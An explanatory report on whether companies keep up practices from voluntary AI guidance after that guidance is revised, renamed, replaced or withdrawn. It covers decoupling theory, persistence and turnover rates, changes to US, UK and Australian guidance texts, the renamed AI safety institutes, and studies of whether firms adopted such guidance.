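# Do companies keep following voluntary AI guidance after it is replaced or withdrawn?

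## What does it mean to keep following voluntary guidance?

Voluntary AI guidance is published advice on building or using artificial intelligence that companies are not legally required to follow. Some of it is routine, such as putting one senior manager in charge of AI, and some is highly technical, such as testing whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Governments, industry groups and AI developers all write such guidance and later rewrite, rename or drop it. Companies that adopted the recommended practices may then continue them or stop.

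To "keep following" guidance could mean complying with its current version or continuing to do what the old version recommended. Only the second is possible once the guidance has no current version. A *voluntary framework* is any published set of practices that a company may follow but is not legally required to, whoever wrote it. A practice *persists* if the company still carries it out after the framework behind it has been changed, replaced or withdrawn, and *lapses* if the company no longer does. *Relabelling* means continuing the same practice but crediting it to a different framework.

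### Who writes voluntary frameworks

Government guidance usually addresses every organisation in a country. Australia's current text, the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), sets out six practices for organisations that develop or use AI. Many of its recommendations are concrete enough to check, such as keeping a register of all the organisation's AI systems, including any AI embedded in human-resources software. Companies do not sign guidance of this kind, so there is no list of adopters, and researchers have to ask companies whether they follow it.

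Joint pledges list their *signatories*, the companies that have publicly joined. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a pledge that *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. An earlier administration had obtained a pledge from seven companies in July 2023. That September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced commitments from eight more.

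A company can also write rules for itself. A *frontier safety policy* is an AI developer's published rules for handling severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, for example, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and an updated one in February 2026. Because the developer writes the policy it is supposed to follow, it can change a rule it finds inconvenient.

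### What can happen to a framework

| Event | What happens to the text |
|---|---|
| Revision | The publisher changes the wording and keeps the text in force |
| Renaming | The title changes and the content does not |
| Replacement | A new text takes over from an old one on the same subject |
| Consolidation | Several texts become one |
| Withdrawal | The publisher rescinds or deletes the text, or declares it out of use, and puts nothing in its place |
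| Expiry | A pledge ends on a date, or after an event, that its own wording specified |

Publishers do not use these words consistently. The National AI Centre describes its 2025 guidance as the first update to the *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. In a notice, the department says that the standard is "no longer in use" and that the newer practices have replaced it. By the definitions above, this was a replacement rather than a consolidation because the new guidance replaced a single text, even though it condensed ten "guardrails" into six practices.

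Tracing a practice through such a change requires a *crosswalk*, a table showing which items in the new text correspond to which items in the old one. Without one, readers can't tell whether a company that reported meeting "eight of ten" items under the old text and "six of six" under the new one is doing more, less or the same.

It can be hard to tell when voluntary guidance has expired. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), noted that the 2023 pledge was to stay in effect until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" arrived. People can disagree about whether a given law does that. They can also mistake the end of a related document for the end of the pledge. President Biden's executive order on AI was a separate, binding instrument. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out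 in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that its later rescission did not undo the companies' commitments.

### The text, the statement, the practice and the outcome

In the AI register example, the published text is the recommendation to keep a register. The company's statement is its claim, on its website or in a survey, that it keeps one. The practice is keeping the register, with someone adding each new system when the company buys it. The outcome is any benefit from the register. For example, an employee might use it to find out who is responsible for a recruitment tool and have the tool switched off before it wrongly rejects several hundred applicants.

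Observing any one of these may reveal little about the others. Texts are the easiest to study because old versions often survive in web archives. Practices are much harder to study because the evidence is inside the company. Practices can also differ greatly from stated views, even while guidance is in force. The law firm Maddocks reports that in Australia's 2025 Responsible AI Index, a survey of organisations, 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI performance but only 29% had been able to implement responsible AI practices. Both figures are based on survey answers, not inspections of the organisations' systems.

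Neither making a public statement nor removing one proves whether a company still follows voluntary guidance. In March 2025 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, noticed that Anthropic's website no longer carried the company's 2023 White House commitments. People of Color in Tech reported in *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) that co-founder Jack Clark replied that the removal was not a change in substance and that Anthropic still followed the commitments. Confirming this would have required examining the testing and security work that the commitments described.

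Web pages also disappear for routine reasons. Wang and colleagues, who scored 16 signatories of the 2023 pledge on 30 yes-or-no indicators, complain that companies often remove documents from their websites or bury them several layers deep. They used only what the companies had published, so a zero means they did not find enough public evidence. The company may have done the work without writing about it, and apart from one commitment on public reporting, the signatories had not promised to publish such evidence. A second scoring after a website redesign could show a fall even if nothing had changed inside the company.

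A page that stays online is equally weak evidence that a company still follows the guidance. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources updated its page on the Australian standard in December 2025, six weeks after the successor appeared, and the page still introduced the ten guardrails and explained how to use them, with a note pointing to the newer text. A company could likewise leave up a description of a review board that has stopped meeting. Dated archives are slightly more useful. Anthropic now keeps half-yearly copies of its page on voluntary commitments, which let a reader see when its statements changed but don't show whether it changed its conduct.

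That page also shows why relabelling is so easy. Where Anthropic describes how it tests models for risk, it lists four frameworks to which the work is relevant: a G7 code of conduct, two pledges made in Seoul and an industry alliance. If one of them disappeared, the company could delete its name from the list and keep testing as before.

### Decoupling

Sociologists use the term *decoupling* for a gap between what an organisation says it has adopted and what it does. The idea goes back to Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They wanted to explain why so many organisations had similar departments, programmes and written procedures when research kept finding that these were only loosely connected to the daily work. They argued that organisations adopt such structures largely because the surrounding society regards them as proper. A firm with the expected structures gains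 legitimacy, which brings resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not the structures make it more efficient.

Rules that look right to outsiders often fit the work badly. Enforcing them strictly would disrupt the work, and abandoning them would damage the organisation's reputation. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations respond by decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure while letting the work depart from it. Managers leave matters to professionals, set vague goals and avoid close inspection. In one of their examples, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates. Meyer and Rowan did not regard decoupling as fraud. Staff may still work hard and in good faith, coordinating informally in ways that no written procedure describes.

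Meyer and Rowan's theory implies that researchers can't tell whether a company still follows old guidance just by checking whether it has kept its AI policy. A company whose policy was mostly for show can delete it without any practice lapsing, because it did little of what the policy described. Another company may drop its policy while its engineers keep running the same tests out of habit or professional pride. The two look identical from outside. Companies that keep their policies are just as hard to judge, because Meyer and Rowan expected organisations in one industry to look alike on paper but differ considerably in practice.

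The gap between a company's stated commitments and its routine work need not start with senior management. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, a review of research on companies' AI principles, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) describe staff who are unsure what a principle requires of them or who assume another team is responsible. They call the reverse process, in which a stated commitment becomes part of routine work, *recoupling*. In the wider literature, they find that recoupling usually takes outside pressure, such as regulation or audits, or commitment from senior management.

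Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that this gap between policy and practice was only half of the subject. They distinguished two forms:

- **Policy–practice decoupling:** the organisation has a policy and does not carry it out.
- **Means–ends decoupling:** the organisation does carry the policy out, but the activity has little connection to the goal it is meant to serve.

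They considered means–ends decoupling the more common and more consequential form today, because outside demands for accountability push organisations to do what they said they would. Where it is hard to tell whether an activity works, organisations keep adding internal structures, reform constantly and divert resources from their main purpose. In a companion study, *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) called the two forms symbolic adoption and symbolic implementation, and looked for them among 200 charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. Of these, 93 had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Some of their leaders had become fervent believers in planning, while others struggled or failed to put the plan into effect. A count of plans would have hidden these differences.

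In a similar case from AI, Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, but also noted that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. It is therefore unclear how much the partnerships help to protect children. The same problem arises in research on corporate social responsibility, the voluntary social and environmental programmes of companies. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) urges researchers to move from studying whether companies carry out such activities to studying how the activities affect the environment and society. A company can keep up a practice for years without it doing much good, and dropping a useless practice may do no harm.

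### The persistence rate

Persistence can be expressed as a number if someone has taken a *baseline*, a measurement of what companies did before the framework changed:

**persistence rate = old practices still in place ÷ old practices in place at baseline**

In an invented example, a firm carries out 8 of the 10 practices that a government recommends, and the government then replaces its guidance. A year later the firm still carries out 6 of those 8 practices and has added 2 from the new guidance. Its persistence rate is 6 ÷ 8, or 75%. Its total is still 8, so a surveyor who counted only the total would report no change, even though the firm had dropped a quarter of its original practices.

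The replacement did not necessarily cause that loss. Firms often drop practices for other reasons, such as a smaller budget or the departure of the person who ran them. To account for this, the firms can be compared with similar firms whose guidance did not change. If those firms kept 80% of their practices over the same year, 20 of the 25 points lost would probably have gone anyway, leaving 5 points to explain. For a single firm with 8 practices, 5 points is meaningless because it is less than half a practice, but across 100 such firms it would be 40 practices out of 800, which is worth investigating.

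The rate depends on how practices are counted. Relabelled practices count as still in place. Researchers should exclude practices that no longer apply from both the numerator and the denominator. If a firm stops using AI to screen job applicants, for example, its checks on the screening tool end because there is no longer a tool to check. Weakened practices are harder to count. If a firm used to test every new system and now tests once a year, a yes-or-no count will record full persistence unless the researcher fixed the required frequency at the start. The rate also gives a policy template the same weight as an independent audit.

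### Why the comparison is rarely possible for AI

Studies usually lack a baseline. Wang and colleagues were the first to comprehensively score companies on the 2023 pledge, but they did so only once, using information available up to the end of 2024. They had no matching scores from before the companies signed, and they could not tell what the companies would have done without the pledge. Some research groups score the same technology companies repeatedly, which is more useful for calculating a persistence rate, but only if the companies and questions stay much the same.

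Surveys of ordinary businesses tend not to meet that condition. If a different set of firms answers each year, the share with an AI register can hold steady while many firms abandon theirs and others start one. Surveyors also tend to rewrite their questions to match new guidance, so they stop collecting data on the old practices just when someone would want to know whether firms still follow them.

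Comparison groups are scarce too. A national government replaces its guidance for every firm in the country on the same day, and firms abroad face different laws and markets. Joint pledges are hard to compare because companies choose whether and when to sign. The seven companies that joined the White House pledge first averaged 69% on Wang and colleagues' scale, against 45% for the eight that joined two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before they were scored, so the researchers suspected that the early group's business practices had suited the pledge better from the start. A comparison of signatories with non-signatories would have the same problem.

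A law that takes effect during the period under study also makes it harder to tell whether a company is following guidance voluntarily. Anthropic now publishes two documents on severe risks, its voluntary policy and a separate framework for complying with California's SB 53 and other regulation. If Anthropic keeps a safeguard that both documents cover, that is only weak evidence of the voluntary policy's influence, because dropping the safeguard might be illegal.

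Even with all of this, a difference of 5 points would be hard to detect from what companies publish. Two members of the team that produced the White House scores independently judged the same 480 items and at first agreed on 363 of them, or about 76%. They settled the rest by discussion.

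## How often is voluntary AI guidance renamed, merged or withdrawn?

Between May 2022 and October 2025, government bodies in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia issued the eleven voluntary AI guidance texts listed below. By the end of June 2026, they had replaced or withdrawn six of them, each between 3 and 32 months after it was issued. The oldest of the five still in place had lasted 41 months.

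Four of the texts come from two American agencies. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the law against discrimination at work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards and guidance.

| Text | Issued | Event | Months in place | The text online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEOC guidance on AI hiring tools and disability | May 2022 | Withdrawal, January 2025 | 32 | Gone; a landing page with broken links remains |
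| White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | October 2022 | Withdrawal, January 2025 | 27 | Gone from the White House website |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | January 2023 | None; revision under way | 41 | Full text, with a notice about the revision |
| EEOC guidance on AI hiring tools and Title VII | May 2023 | Withdrawal, January 2025 | 20 | Gone |
| UK guidance to civil servants on generative AI | June 2023 | None; small edits | 36 | Full text |
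| UK Generative AI Framework for HMG | January 2024 | Replacement, February 2025 | 13 | Marked as withdrawn, with the successor's name |
| NIST Generative AI Profile | July 2024 | None | 23 | Full text |
| Australian Voluntary AI Safety Standard | September 2024 | Replacement, October 2025 | 13 | Full text, with a note on the successor |
| US Labor Department best practices on AI at work | October 2024 | Withdrawal, January 2025 | 3 | Taken down |
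| UK AI Playbook | February 2025 | None | 16 | Full text |
| Australian Guidance for AI Adoption | October 2025 | None | 8 | Full text |

The British texts are for civil servants, but they also affect companies that sell to the government. Bird & Bird's *An “AI Playbook for the UK Government” has been released* gives the example of AI developers hoping to supply public bodies.

### A rough rate

Dividing the number of changes by the time observed gives a turnover rate:

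**turnover rate = changes ÷ framework-years observed**

The average rate was about one change per text every three years. The six texts that changed were in place for a total of 108 months, and the other five had been in place for a total of 124 months by the end of June 2026. Together that is 232 months, or 19.3 years, so six changes is a rate of 0.31 per text per year. The count excludes small edits, such as the link that the British government added to its civil-service guidance in January 2024.

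This rate depends heavily on the change of US president in January 2025, because four of the six changes came within about a week of it. Without those four texts, there are two changes in 12.5 framework-years, a rate of 0.16, or about one change every six years. Both rates come from a short list, so they may not hold for AI guidance in general.

The choice of texts probably pushes the rate up. Withdrawn texts are easier to find than old ones still in force, because law firms alert their clients when an agency takes guidance down but not when it leaves guidance in place. A smaller bias pushes the rate down, because a text that disappeared without anyone noticing would not be on the list. Two of the five surviving texts also replaced others on the list and have had little time to change.

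The list also covers only three countries, and changes elsewhere have often been milder. Japan merged several earlier guidelines into its *AI Guidelines for Business* in 2024. That year the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, updated its 2019 AI principles. Singapore revised its *Model AI Governance Framework* in 2020, a year after the first edition, and later wrote a separate framework for generative AI instead of rewriting the general one. Canada's voluntary code for advanced generative AI dates from September 2023 and, unlike most government guidance, has signatories. Adding cases like these would lower the share of withdrawals, but not necessarily the rate of change.

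### The American withdrawals

The withdrawals began on 20 January 2025, when President Trump rescinded President Biden's binding executive order on AI. NIST's web page about the order, *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, now consists of one sentence recording the rescission. According to the law firm Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025), the new administration then told agencies to review what they had done under the order and suspend anything inconsistent with its own policy.

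*AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach* (Cullen, 2025) reports that the Labor Department took down its best-practice guide that same week, before the EEOC removed its AI documents on Monday 27 January. Some guidance stayed online. K&L Gates' *The Changing Landscape of AI* (2025) describes publications that the two agencies "pulled or updated", and Husch Blackwell's *AI and Workplace Discrimination* mentions guidance that they only labelled as potentially "out of date". An employer reading a page with that label would not know which recommendations the agency had stopped supporting.

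The lost guidance, a 2023 EEOC document, had encouraged employers to check whether an AI hiring tool put a protected group at a disadvantage, whatever the employer's intentions, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). It endorsed the four-fifths rule, which Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Disparate Impact Blow Makes AI Bias Claims Even Tougher* describes. Under this rule, a tool may be discriminatory if a group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the most favoured comparable group. For example, if a screening program passes 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, so the employer should investigate.

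The EEOC declined to comment on the removal when Bloomberg Government asked. National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026) reports that the main AI page returned an error on 21 March 2026, more than a year after the removal. An internet archive held 158 copies of the page, the last full one from 23 December 2024. A page on AI and disability survived, but its links to the detailed guidance and a tip sheet for workers were broken, leaving little except a YouTube video. The article interprets the removal as part of the general rollback of Biden-era policy, not a separate decision about AI in hiring.

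Employers' legal duties did not change with the guidance. Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, still applies to AI hiring tools. So do federal guidelines from 1978 that require employers to justify selection methods with a discriminatory effect. The EEOC also left online a strategic plan that names AI in hiring as an enforcement priority. California, Illinois, Texas and Colorado had meanwhile passed their own rules.

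An employer that still applies the four-fifths rule may do so for fear of violating Title VII, so researchers would learn more from recommendations that no law enforces. The Labor Department's guide, for example, asked developers and employers to be transparent, but it was available for only about three months, so few companies can have based many practices on it.

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights is harder to classify. It set out five principles for automated systems, including that they should be safe and effective. HR Policy Association's *White House Issues Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) noted that the document was non-binding and, by its own wording, not government policy. There was therefore no policy to repeal. The Blueprint disappeared from the White House website as soon as the administration changed, according to *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order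 on AI*, but new administrations routinely replace the whole site. The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* went no further than saying that documents like the Blueprint were "likely no longer operative". This section counts it as a withdrawal because it had no successor.

The same article about Trump's first day says the Blueprint had a profound effect on state and local laws and guidance, and the article's publisher posted a copy of the full text. Even without the website, a company could have kept using the Blueprint from that copy, or complied with a state law that drew on it without knowing where the idea came from.

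Agencies have also removed advice that was never organised into a framework. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, deleted blog posts about AI published under its previous chair, including "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm". Raw Story's *Trump admin raises 'serious concerns' with latest mass scrubbing of gov sites*, relaying a Wired report from October 2025, said the government gave no explanation. The turnover rate excludes such posts. Including them would raise it, but the number of other blog posts to add to the denominator is unknown.

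### New content under the same name

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has kept its name and text longer than any other document in the table. NIST published version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, after a request for information, three workshops and public comments on two drafts. The framework is voluntary and covers every industry, and its recommendations fall under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

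Since then NIST has mostly added documents and left the original unchanged. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* lists a July 2024 profile for generative AI, which applies the framework to the risks of systems that produce text and images, and an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. A draft cybersecurity profile adds AI priorities to NIST's general cybersecurity guidance and replaces no existing framework, according to Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*. A company that adopted version 1.0 in 2023 has had more guidance to read each year but has not had to work out how its existing practices fit into a replacement.

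In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to revise *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In August 2026 the online copy still had its original wording, under a banner about a revised version in progress.

The deletions could affect companies' practices as well as the framework's wording. One category under "govern" recommends that organisations prioritise workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when they manage AI risks. If NIST deletes it, a company that puts people from varied backgrounds on its AI review teams will no longer have that recommendation to support the practice. Other deletions are harder to predict. For example, the framework lists fairness, with harmful biases managed, among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, but the three topics in the Action Plan don't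 clearly include it.

The long delay gives researchers a rare chance to record a baseline. The order and its targets are public and the old text is still in place, so researchers can still ask companies which of the targeted practices they follow.

### New names for the same content

The largest renaming so far is of the technology itself. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The order covers websites, reports, policy documents and letters, but not statutes. The lawyer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or historical documents.

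The order changed the term but kept the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, which Giella (2026) quotes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The definition covers any machine-based system that pursues goals set by humans by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its surroundings. Outside government, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities, but under the order it would include an ordinary program for sorting job applications. Such a program was "AI" in federal documents on 28 September and has since been "super intelligence", with no change to the program or to the employer's duties.

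Agencies have adopted the new term unevenly. NIST last modified its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) the day after the order. The heading uses the new name, but a link just below it still leads to the "AI Risk Management Framework". In November NIST (2026) released a draft report on attacks against "Agentic SI Systems", meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that the department extended the new wording to emails, speeches and job titles but left legal language and historical records unchanged. Giella found a State Department page that introduced a programme as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep the old term.

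A company in California may therefore have to deal with two names for one system. Dickey expects "SI" to appear in federal material while state laws, contracts, internal policies and supplier questionnaires continue to use "AI". Researchers who run an automated search of company reports for "AI risk management" would miss a company that had adopted the federal wording, and could conclude that it had stopped following the guidance when it had only changed the term. The change could still go beyond the name, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose legislation on a federal definition of "super intelligence", and a narrower definition could exclude systems that the current one covers.

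Britain's replacement of its generative AI framework was a change of a different kind, because the scope grew while most of the advice stayed. The original, UK Government's *Generative AI framework for HM Government* (2024), had ten principles, and so has the AI Playbook that replaced it. Set side by side, they match in order and subject:

| Principle | 2024 framework | 2025 Playbook |
|---|---|---|
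| 1. Understanding the technology | Know what generative AI is and where its limits lie | The same for AI in general |
| 2. Law and ethics | Use generative AI lawfully, ethically and responsibly | The same for AI in general |
| 3. Security | Keep generative AI tools secure | Use AI securely |
| 4. Human control | Keep meaningful human control at the right stage | Essentially unchanged |
| 5. Life cycle | Manage the whole life of a generative AI system | The same for AI in general |
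| 6. Choice of tool | Use the right tool for the job | Unchanged |
| 7. Openness | Be open and collaborative | Unchanged |
| 8. Buying | Involve commercial colleagues from the start | Unchanged |
| 9. Skills | Have the skills to build and use generative AI | The same for AI in general |
| 10. Assurance | Apply the principles alongside the organisation's own policies | Unchanged |

A department that used a chatbot to draft letters could follow either the 2024 framework or the Playbook without changing much. The Playbook was new guidance for a department that used older machine-learning methods to flag suspicious benefit claims, because the framework had not covered such systems. Government Digital Service's *Launching the Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) says the purpose of the update was to widen the guidance's scope, and lists computer vision and speech recognition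 among the additions.

The UK Government also made changes outside the ten principles. The Playbook lists its differences from the framework, and although this list is less precise than a crosswalk, it is still useful. According to the list, the government expanded the sections on ethics and on working with outside groups, and moved its advice on building AI systems into separate articles and online courses. A reader who compared only the two main documents might think the government had dropped that advice.

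### The renamed institutes

The British and American AI safety institutes both got new names in 2025. The turnover rate excludes them because it covers only texts. But the institutes test AI models and work with developers on voluntary standards and agreements, so their priorities affect what those developers are asked to do.

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Ten days later Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. Computer Weekly quoted him as saying that the institute's work "won't change", but the official announcement, UK Government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also introduced a new team on criminal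 misuse. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* concluded that the institute would stop focusing on bias and free speech. Both accounts could be right if bias had been a small part of the work. The security researchers could then carry on as before, but a company that wanted help with testing for bias would have to look elsewhere.

The American institute's new mandate differed more openly from the old one. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists several tasks that are familiar for a safety institute, including helping industry to develop voluntary standards, making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating AI models for dangerous abilities. The evaluations are to concentrate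 on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI is also to serve national competition by assessing the AI systems of adversaries and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

Observers disagreed about whether the continuity or the change mattered more. A statement in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation and speed. The list of tasks partly supports both views. Developers that had been submitting models for biosecurity tests could continue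 largely as before, but those hoping for guidance on risks that are harder to demonstrate had reason to expect less of it.

### Is frequent revision a good thing?

The main argument for frequently revising AI guidance is that the technology changes quickly. NIST released version 1.0 of its framework two months after ChatGPT launched, before most businesses had used generative AI, and had to add a profile for it the following year. NIST had expected something like this, calling the framework a "living document" and promising regular reviews. Guidance that no longer matches the systems companies use can also encourage decoupling, since staff may complete the recommended checks without learning much about the risks.

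Companies may also find guidance too long or too technical. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources acknowledged that some of the language in the earlier standard was technical, and it calls its 2025 text "updated and simplified guidance for industry". Losing some detail is reasonable if simpler guidance leads more small firms to adopt the practices. The firms that worked hardest on the old version gain least from the simplification, because they have to match their existing procedures to the new headings.

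The argument against frequent revision is that companies lose track of which guidance is current, and even governments have this difficulty. The last listed update to the UK Government's *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI* (2023) added a link to its *Generative AI Framework for HMG* in January 2024. The framework lasted until February 2025, according to DWF's *UK Government launches new 'AI Playbook'* (2025), so the link was current for about a year. Readers who follow it now find a withdrawal notice and need another step to reach the Playbook. The OECD's database of AI policies also lagged, listing the National AI Centre's October 2025 guidance only on 29 June 2026, eight months after publication.

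Commercial websites also introduce errors. The software vendor CallSphere announced in *NIST AI RMF 2.0 update* (2026) that NIST had published a draft version 2.0 of its framework on 8 April 2026, with a section on AI agents. NIST's own page from June lists only the 7 April concept note on critical infrastructure and a statement that version 1.0 is under revision. The draft did not exist, so a compliance manager who relied on the announcement could have wasted weeks preparing for it.

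Mistakes like that matter more when a law refers to voluntary guidance. A March 2026 National Law Review article described Colorado's AI law as offering businesses a defence if they followed the NIST framework, and advised employers in several states to build their AI governance around the framework. A deletion that NIST makes on White House orders could change what those employers must do to defend themselves in state court.

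Much of the confusion comes from how publishers handle a change, so revising less often is only one remedy. The British government marked its old framework as withdrawn, named the successor and listed the differences. Australia left its old standard online with a dated note. Both governments replaced their guidance after about 13 months, sooner than the EEOC withdrew either of its documents, but a company could find out within a few minutes what had happened. An employer who followed a bookmark to the EEOC's AI page found an error message and could not tell whether the agency had changed its advice or moved the page.

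## Did companies follow the guidance in the first place?

A company can only drop a practice it once adopted, so a firm that never kept a register of its AI systems had none to abandon when the government replaced the guidance recommending one. Evidence on adoption while guidance was in force is patchy, but it suggests most companies followed only part of it. Ordinary businesses have reported doing more each year, while the leading AI developers disclosed more in 2024 and mostly less in 2025.

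### Counting principles

Much of the early research studied published texts. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation, began an inventory of AI ethics guidelines in 2019. *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) reported that the inventory held more than 160 guidelines, most from Europe and the United States. Only a fraction had the means to enforce their requirements. *Analysis calls for practical approach to regulate ethical aspects of AI*, from CEPIS, an association of European computing societies, puts the number with concrete enforcement proposals at ten, or about 6%.

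Jobin and colleagues reviewed AI ethics guidelines in 2019 to see whether they agreed. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the guidelines converged on five principles: transparency, justice, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. They differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to carry them out. Two companies could therefore both promise "justice", with one measuring its hiring tool's results for each group of applicants and the other sending its engineers on a course. Corrêa (2023) extended this kind of review to 200 documents in *Worldwide AI Ethics*, again looking for a consensus on principles.

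Such counts show which recommendations are common and how rarely anyone is responsible for enforcing them, but not whether companies adopted them. A company might follow guidance that has no enforcement clause because its customers ask about it, and ignore guidance that has one. AlgorithmWatch argues that a public promise still has some value because employees, campaigners and academics can hold the company to it, but that outsiders may see the promise as window-dressing if the company sets up no governance to go with it.

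AlgorithmWatch last updated the inventory in April 2020 and stopped accepting submissions in April 2024, after finding neither funding nor enough volunteers. The archived database still lists 167 guidelines, so a researcher could check how many remain in force.

### Does reading a code change decisions?

Unenforced guidance might still work if the people who build software read it and take it seriously. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, intends its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decisions, and in 2018 it updated the code for the first time since 1992. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code influences the ethical decisions of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States.

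Participants imagined joining a fictional company as a lead developer. The researchers randomly divided them into two groups and told one that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the other group that the backbone was the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then responded to 11 scenarios by choosing one of two actions or "unsure". Most scenarios came from dilemmas that programmers had described online. One resembled the case of an engineer who took self-driving car code home from Waymo, and another resembled Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests.

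The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. In the Waymo scenario, 5 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code chose to download the data to a personal hard drive, compared with 6 of the 56 who had not. In a 2018 NC State press release, Murphy-Hill said that keeping the code up to date was admirable but asked what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour.

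An experiment of this size could have missed a moderate effect. In the scenario about collecting user data, 28% of the students who saw the code chose the first action, compared with 44% of those who didn't. Among professionals, the figures were 31% and 39%. Both gaps are in the same direction, but a few gaps like these will appear by chance when there are 11 scenarios and two sets of participants. McNamara and colleagues also cite several experiments in other fields in which people with a code made fewer unethical choices, and two that found no effect.

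Reading a code once for a questionnaire also differs greatly from working under a rule that a manager checks. The result applies best to a document that a company circulates and then forgets. Replacing or deleting one would probably change few decisions.

News stories may have had more influence than the code. None of the nineteen students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal said they would write the cheating software, while some of the other students said they would. But the researchers did not choose which students knew about the scandal, and students who follow such news may have been more cautious anyway.

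Newer work has not settled whether companies follow AI guidance. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) argues that an organisation can know the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, match its own activities to it and produce the expected documents without getting any better at detecting or correcting problems. The evidence comes from a simulation in which language models played an organisation's staff. This can suggest where staff might get stuck, but it can't measure what real staff do.

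### Staff who promote AI ethics

Interviews inside companies explain why a company may not act on a principle it has published. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a qualitative study of people employed to work on AI ethics, found gaps between companies' policies, practices and outcomes. Senior managers gave the work too little support, and companies put products and their performance figures first. The ethics staff had little formal authority and relied on personal influence.

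If one of these employees wants a bias test before a product launch and no rule requires it, they have to persuade a product team whose targets are a launch date and a number of users. Pushing too hard may damage the employee's career, a risk the study found could be particularly acute for people from marginalised backgrounds. If the test goes ahead, it may be only because that employee insisted. A researcher taking a baseline would count the test as an adopted practice, but the company might stop testing if the employee resigned, even if the guidance hadn't changed.

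Later studies describe more adoption. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of empirical research, concludes that companies' use of responsible-AI policies, processes and tools has risen steadily. In the more recent studies, many participants already used such tools and had adapted public ones to their own work. More participants also wrote model cards, which are short standard descriptions of an AI model. A 2024 study in the review found organisations turning voluntary frameworks into mandatory checklists and internal audits, and another found practitioners building the NIST framework into company procedures.

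The review compares different people at different companies and does not follow any one company over time. People who agree to an interview about responsible AI may also work at companies that do more of it. The rise is plausible, particularly because surveys also suggest one, but interviews can't show what share of companies has adopted a given practice.

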